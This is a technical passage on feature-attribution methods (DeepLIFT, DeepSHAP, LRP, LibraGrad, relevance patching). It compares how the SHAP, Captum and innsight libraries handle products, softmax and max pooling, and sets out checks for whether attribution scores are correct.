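$$\mathrm{SiLU}(Wx)\odot Vx, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Both branches are 0 when $x$ is 0, provided the layer has no biases. Halving therefore gives the exact Shapley values of the two branches for a zero reference, so it suits these layers better than it suits sigmoid gates or attention.

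Mehri and colleagues base halving on completeness, in the version that requires the scores of the features and biases to add up to the output. If both factors of a product satisfy this condition, ordinary gradients give scores that add up to twice the product. Multiplying the gradients of the two branches by $a$ and $b$ corrects the total whenever $a + b = 1$, so completeness allows a split of 0.9 and 0.1 as well as an equal one. If one branch doesn't satisfy the condition, they treat it as a constant and pass the whole gradient through the other.

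Mehri and colleagues' full set of rules, called LibraGrad, treats attention weights and the denominators of normalisation as constants and halves the gradients of gated layers. It handles activations such as GELU as Arras and colleagues do. The rules are largely the same as the LRP rules for transformers, although Mehri and colleagues derived theirs as corrections to the gradient.

### Tests on transformers

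Arras and colleagues compared the two versions of LRP on the verb-agreement task described earlier. For each model, they used about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences with at least one distracting noun between subject and verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb and used only sentences that the model got right. The table extends the earlier results and again shows the percentage of cases in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. It includes ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights and standard deviations as constants but doesn't trace contributions back through the feed-forward layers.

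| Model | Gradient times input | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 29 | 69 | 78 | – | 8 |
| BERT large | 21 | 56 | 64 | – | 8 |
| GPT-2 small | 26 | 74 | 71 | 87 | 28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 32 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37 | 69 | 88 | 69 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38 | 75 | 89 | 61 | 24 |

Every repaired method did far better than gradient times input, but the best repair varied by model. AttnLRP did best on BERT and Llama, but on GPT-2 both methods that treat attention as constant beat it. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Llama's gated feed-forward layers may account for part of the gap on that model, because the two LRP versions also treat the products in those layers differently. BERT has no such layers, so they can't explain the gap there.

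Even AttnLRP placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 22% for LRP and 18% for gradient times input. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb relied on the subject. This assumption is plausible, but the test applies a linguistic standard, and scores could meet it without being close to the Shapley values.

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on image classifiers from eight model families. They covered parts of each image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell, with higher results meaning a faster fall. On a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, they averaged the results over four datasets with 1,000 images each:

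| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 36.6 | – |
| Random scores | 26.9 | – |

FullGrad+ adds up gradient-times-input scores from every layer and includes the biases. Correcting the gradients raised its result by almost 15 points, but raised that of plain gradient times input by only 1.1. On a dataset of medical X-rays, the result for plain gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6, although Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal. The correction seems to help most when a method combines several layers.

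### Relevance patching inside language models

The same rules also help researchers locate the parts of a language model that produce a behaviour. The standard test, *activation patching*, runs the model on two prompts, replaces one component's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measures how the prediction changes. This requires a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each component's output between the prompts by the gradient with respect to that output. *Relevance patching*, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces that gradient with an LRP coefficient and, like attribution patching, takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

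The repairs matter here because a component often feeds both factors of a later product. For example, if $f = x^2$ and patching changes $x$ from 3 to 0, the output falls by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 18. Halving the gradient gives the correct 9. If a component feeds only one factor, the ordinary gradient is exact and halving it gives half the true effect.

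Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching and RelP on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a drink to A", where the model has to predict the final name. The second prompt of each pair swaps the roles of the two names. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the seven other models, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma families. The gains were largest for feed-forward outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward layers, so RelP's gain there must come from the rules for attention, normalisation and GELU.

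These are large improvements in approximating activation patching, not the Shapley value. Activation patching switches one component while everything else keeps its original value, which is only one of the cases a Shapley value averages over. The prompts also came from only three sentence templates, and the correlation again ignores the scale of the scores.

In a second test, Jafari and colleagues looked for the internal features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The sets of features they found with RelP were about as faithful to the model's behaviour as those they found with integrated gradients, which needs additional passes.

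Later papers have adopted RelP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) holds attention and normalisation constant and halves the gradients in gated layers. It computes the coefficients on the altered prompt, so its scores estimate the effect of restoring the original activations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests RelP and other methods on the interpretability benchmark MIB, and cites work that found RelP effective for locating individual neurons that affect a language model's output.

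## Running the computation and checking the result

Most libraries that compute DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP scores implement the Rescale rule, but they differ in how they treat operations that Rescale doesn't cover. SHAP, the Python package that accompanies Lundberg and Lee's paper, computes DeepSHAP with its DeepExplainer class. According to a comment in an older copy of *deep_tf.py*, the class's TensorFlow code, the package does not use RevealCancel. Captum, Meta's PyTorch library, also supported only Rescale in June 2026.

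Of the six packages that Koenen and Wright compared, only the original deeplift package and their own R package, innsight, offer both DeepLIFT rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. SHAP and Captum attach small functions called hooks to the network, and each hook changes the gradient at one operation during the backward pass. Koenen and Wright point out that this suits rules that treat each layer independently, but RevealCancel does not treat layers that way.

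| | SHAP (TensorFlow code) | Captum (June 2026) | innsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT rules | Rescale | Rescale | Rescale, RevealCancel |
| Max pooling | Cross-maximum rule | Cross-maximum rule | Winner takes all, or average pooling |
| Softmax | Splits it into simpler steps | Depends on how the programmer wrote it | Skips it by default if it comes last |
| Products of two signals | Two-factor rule | Two-factor rule | Accepts no such layer |
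| Module used twice | No conflict, because it handles single operations | Stops with an error | Accepts only sequential torch models |
| Unsupported operation | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Cannot convert the model |
| Check of the sum | On by default | On request | Plots show the sum and its target |

The DeepLIFT implementations in Captum and innsight default to a reference of zeros, while DeepExplainer requires the user to supply a set of references. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 of them. With $N$ references, the sampling error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as long but cuts the error only by a factor of about three.

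### Max pooling and products

The cross-maximum rule compares the largest value in the actual run with the largest in the reference run. It assigns any increase from the reference entirely to the input that is largest in the actual run, and any decrease entirely to the input that is largest in the reference run. For $\max(a, b)$ at $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 2)$, the scores are 1 and 0. Their sum is correct, but the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. So neither library uses the exact algorithm for maxima that Lundberg and Lee proposed.

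innsight can treat max pooling as average pooling in the backward pass. That happens to give 1.5 and −0.5 here, but with reference $(0, 0)$ it gives 1.5 and 0.5, which fall short of the output change of 3.

Captum's 2026 source contains an important addition for products. Its hooks see only operations that the programmer has wrapped in a module, such as `nn.ReLU`. They miss plain function calls like `torch.exp(x)` or `a * b`, which would otherwise keep their ordinary gradients. The new code intercepts many of these calls:

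- Exponentials, squares and common activation functions get the Rescale ratio.
- Products, divisions, and minima and maxima of two signals get the average of each input's effect over the two switching orders. For a product, this is the two-factor rule.
- In a matrix product, each matrix gets the average of the other matrix's actual and reference values as its multiplier.
- Max pooling gets the cross-maximum rule, and softmax gets the treatment described below.

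Captum uses the ordinary gradient for any operation that isn't on its supported list, and it gives no warning. The list doesn't include layer normalisation, SiLU or PyTorch's fused attention function, so many transformers get a mixture of DeepLIFT multipliers and plain gradients. Captum also can't access the gates inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU layers, and its documentation suggests building custom versions.

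SHAP's PyTorch code may have a similar gap. The version gabrieltseng proposed on GitHub tracked module objects instead of individual operations, though later versions may differ.

Even supported products can get wrong scores when the contributions to one factor cancel. For $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)\,x_3$ at $(1, 1, 2)$ with a reference of zeros, the first factor is 1 in both runs, so computing its multiplier would require dividing by zero. SHAP's TensorFlow code sets the multiplier to 0, and Captum uses the ordinary gradient. Working through the two programs by hand gives scores of $(0, 0, 2)$ for SHAP and $(2, -2, 2)$ for Captum. The exact Shapley values are $(1, -1, 2)$, and all three sets add up to 2.

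Captum's new code also identifies which tensors (arrays of numbers) contain an actual half and a reference half, partly by their shape. If a programmer multiplies the data by a trainable matrix with as many rows as the doubled batch, the code can misidentify that matrix as one of these tensors. Using `nn.Linear` avoids the problem, and running the same input in batches of different sizes would reveal it.

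### Softmax

For the module `nn.Softmax`, Captum divides the change in each probability by the change in the same class's logit, which ignores the effect of the other logits. For the function `softmax`, it subtracts the largest logit from all of them to avoid overflow, then applies separate rules to the exponentials, their sum and the division. SHAP's TensorFlow code also uses this second method.

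Suppose two logits rise from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, and the user explains the probability of the second class, which rises from 0.50 to 0.73:

| Treatment | First logit | Second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, `nn.Softmax` | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Captum, function call; SHAP | 0.23 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Exact Shapley values | −0.19 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

The function version gives all the credit to the logit that counted against the second class. The second logit is the largest in both runs, so the subtraction sets it to 0 each time and it gets no score. This is another reason to explain logits, although the usage example in Captum's documentation uses a network that returns probabilities. innsight explains the logit by default.

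Explaining logits doesn't help with softmax inside attention. In the small attention head from the previous section, the first attention score rises from 0 to 2.2 while the second stays at 0. The function version correctly attributes 7 to the value, but it attributes 0 instead of 2 to the first score. The missing 2 goes to the second score, where the code multiplies it by a change of zero. If the second score had changed by 0.001, it would have received almost all of the 2.

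### How closely the packages agree

Koenen and Wright tested whether innsight gives the same scores as five Python packages. They built 32 dense and convolutional architectures with ReLU or tanh units and randomly initialised each one 50 times, which gave 1,600 shallow, untrained models. They ran each model on 16 random inputs and accepted a mean absolute difference of up to $10^{-6}$ as rounding error.

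Most DeepLIFT scores agreed within that limit. A few Rescale scores differed by as much as $10^{-3}$, and all the Rescale differences above the limit came from tanh networks, where saturated units make the divisions inaccurate. innsight's DeepSHAP scores largely matched those of Captum 0.6.0 but differed from those of SHAP 0.44.0, mainly because of max pooling. Koenen and Wright attribute the cross-maximum rule to SHAP alone, but Captum's 2026 source also contains it, so the comparison may not hold for current versions.

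Agreement between packages makes it less likely that the scores contain programming errors, but it doesn't show that they are close to Shapley values, because the packages share the same approximation. The test networks also didn't multiply signals together.

The packages differ more in speed. On dense networks with many layers, innsight took 10 to 15 times as long as Captum, though every package needed only a few seconds per explanation.

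### Comparing the sum with the output difference

Completeness gives the cheapest check. For attributions $a_i$, compute

$$\delta = \sum_i a_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x')\bigr].$$

If $\delta$ is clearly different from 0, the backward pass has probably treated some operation incorrectly. For a product $ab$ with ordinary gradients, the error is easy to derive:

$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b - (ab - a'b') = \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

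The sum is therefore wrong only if both factors change, so a test input that leaves a gate at its reference value can't reveal that the library mishandles the gate.

DeepExplainer runs this check by default, and its TensorFlow code stops with an error if the difference reaches 0.01. This limit doesn't depend on the scale of the output. If the output changes by only 0.005, scores of zero would pass. When outputs are in the thousands, rounding error alone may exceed the limit. Comparing $\delta$ with the size of the output change is better.

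The TensorFlow code also averages over the references before it checks the sum, so a positive error for one reference can cancel a negative error for another. Captum's DeepLiftShap returns a separate $\delta$ for each input-reference pair, but only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`.

If the check fails, the user can find the faulty operation by repeating the check on hidden layers. The contributions of all the units in a layer should add up to the output change, provided that no connection bypasses the layer. Captum's LayerDeepLift computes these contributions. If the user works down from the output, the faulty operation is just above the first layer whose sum is wrong.

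A wrong split can pass this check. For the threshold unit at $(3, 1)$, Rescale gives $(0.75, 0.25)$ and the exact Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$, but both pairs add up to 1.

### Computing exact values on a small case

To check the split, the user needs exact Shapley values for at least a few inputs. Twelve features give $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ mixed inputs, so the calculation takes 4,096 forward passes per reference, or 409,600 for 100 references.

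Shapley values can also be calculated exactly for a network with more inputs, for example by choosing a reference that differs from the actual input in only 12 features. The other features then have Shapley values of 0. The results apply only to this comparison, so it helps to repeat the calculation with different sets of features.

The other way is to group the features, for example into 12 patches of an image, and switch each group as a whole. The user then adds up the one-pass scores within each group and compares the totals with the groups' exact values. These can differ even when every one-pass score is exact, because a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a reference of zeros, Rescale gives each feature its exact value of $1/3$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group, their scores add up to $2/3$,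 but the group's exact value is $1/2$, because the output of 1 is now split equally between two players instead of three.

A disagreement between groups is therefore a reason to look more closely, preferably by sampling random feature orders for the individual features. Large errors and wrong signs are the most important to follow up. In the softmax example, this check would show that the first logit should have a negative score.

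### Rewriting the network

Rescale scores can depend on how a network is wired, as they did when a threshold moved from one unit to another. To see how much of a score comes from the wiring, the user can rewrite part of the network in an equivalent form, confirm that the outputs are the same on many inputs, and compare the new scores with the old ones.

Some ways of rewriting a network should leave the scores unchanged, so they are useful for finding bugs. For example, any pre-activation $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The Rescale multipliers of the two parts add up to 1, so replacing $z$ with this expression shouldn't change the Rescale scores. If the scores do change, the library is probably not applying its rule to the new units.

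Other rewrites change which rule the library uses. In Captum, replacing `nn.Softmax` with the function call moves the whole 0.23 from one logit to the other. innsight uses Rescale instead of RevealCancel if there is batch normalisation between a convolution and its activation. At prediction time, batch normalisation is a fixed scaling and shift, so the user can fold it into the convolution's weights and biases to get RevealCancel back.

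If two equivalent networks give different scores for the same input, at least one set of scores is wrong, because the networks have the same Shapley values. Matching scores are weaker evidence of correctness, since gradient times input passes this check even when its scores are wrong.

### Randomising the later layers

The last check is the weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and others proposed in 2018. Sixt and colleagues ran it on many modified backpropagation rules, and only DeepLIFT passed.

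Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmaps using SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. For many of the rules, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they randomised some of the convolutional layers. These rules also gave almost the same heatmap for the correct class as for a randomly chosen one, whereas the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8 here. LRP's basic rule also passed, but they count it as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input in their ReLU networks.

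The failures come from multiplying many matrices without negative entries. LRP's z-plus rule passes relevance down through a matrix of positive shares at each layer. Suppose each layer has two units and uses the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The relevance starts at $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for the other. After one layer it is $(0.7, 0.3)$ for the first class and $(0.4, 0.6)$ for the second. After five layers it is about $(0.572, 0.428)$ and $(0.570, 0.430)$, so the two explanations are almost identical. Each layer mixes the two columns in positive proportions, which brings the results closer together.

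Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which maps every vector onto the same line. The later layers can then change only the heatmap's scale or sign, and normalising it for display removes the scale. Even in a six-layer network, two random starting vectors ended up with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999 under the z-plus rule.

DeepLIFT's Linear rule prevents this by mixing signs, because a matrix with negative entries can keep different explanations distinct. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ keeps the two starting vectors at right angles no matter how often one applies it. But negative entries aren't always enough, since LRP's alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ has them and still failed.

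*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues instead that these heatmaps represent the input information the network used, and that researchers misread them as a score for each input. It also criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new.

Randomising the last layer sometimes only flips the sign of a heatmap, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each new heatmap with an inverted copy. The heatmaps themselves are also worth inspecting. When Sixt and colleagues used LRP's basic rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones, one network's heatmaps changed mostly because some regions became stronger or weaker, while the fine structure stayed the same.

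Passing the test shows only that the scores depend on the later layers, not that they are close to the Shapley values.

### From symptom to remedy

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline or the backpropagation rule. Recording the library version, the baseline, the output being explained and the rule used for each kind of layer makes the problems below much easier to diagnose.

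| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sum differs clearly from the output change | An unsupported operation, or a product with ordinary gradients | Check layer by layer, then rewrite the operation in supported steps |
| The sum is slightly off, mainly with tanh or sigmoid units | Rounding errors at saturated units | Use double precision |
| Captum reports missing input or output attributes | The network uses one module more than once | Create a separate module for each use |
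| All scores are near 0 although the output changed | Gradient times input at saturated units | Use Rescale with a suitable reference |
| A feature that should matter gets exactly 0 | Its value equals the reference value | Average over several references |
| The sum is right but exact values on a small case differ | Features interact inside nonlinear units | Try RevealCancel, or sample feature orders |
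| Scores for a probability have implausible signs | The library's softmax rule | Explain the logit or a difference between logits |
| Equivalent networks get different scores | The rule depends on the wiring | Sample Shapley values for the features in dispute |
| SHAP and innsight disagree on the same network | Different rules for max pooling | Compute exact values for a small case |
| innsight gives the same scores for both DeepLIFT rules | Batch normalisation separates the activation from its layer, or all terms at each unit have the same sign | Fold the normalisation into the layer and compare again |
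| Heatmaps hardly change between classes or after randomisation | A rule that passes on only positive relevance | Use DeepLIFT or another rule that passes this test |
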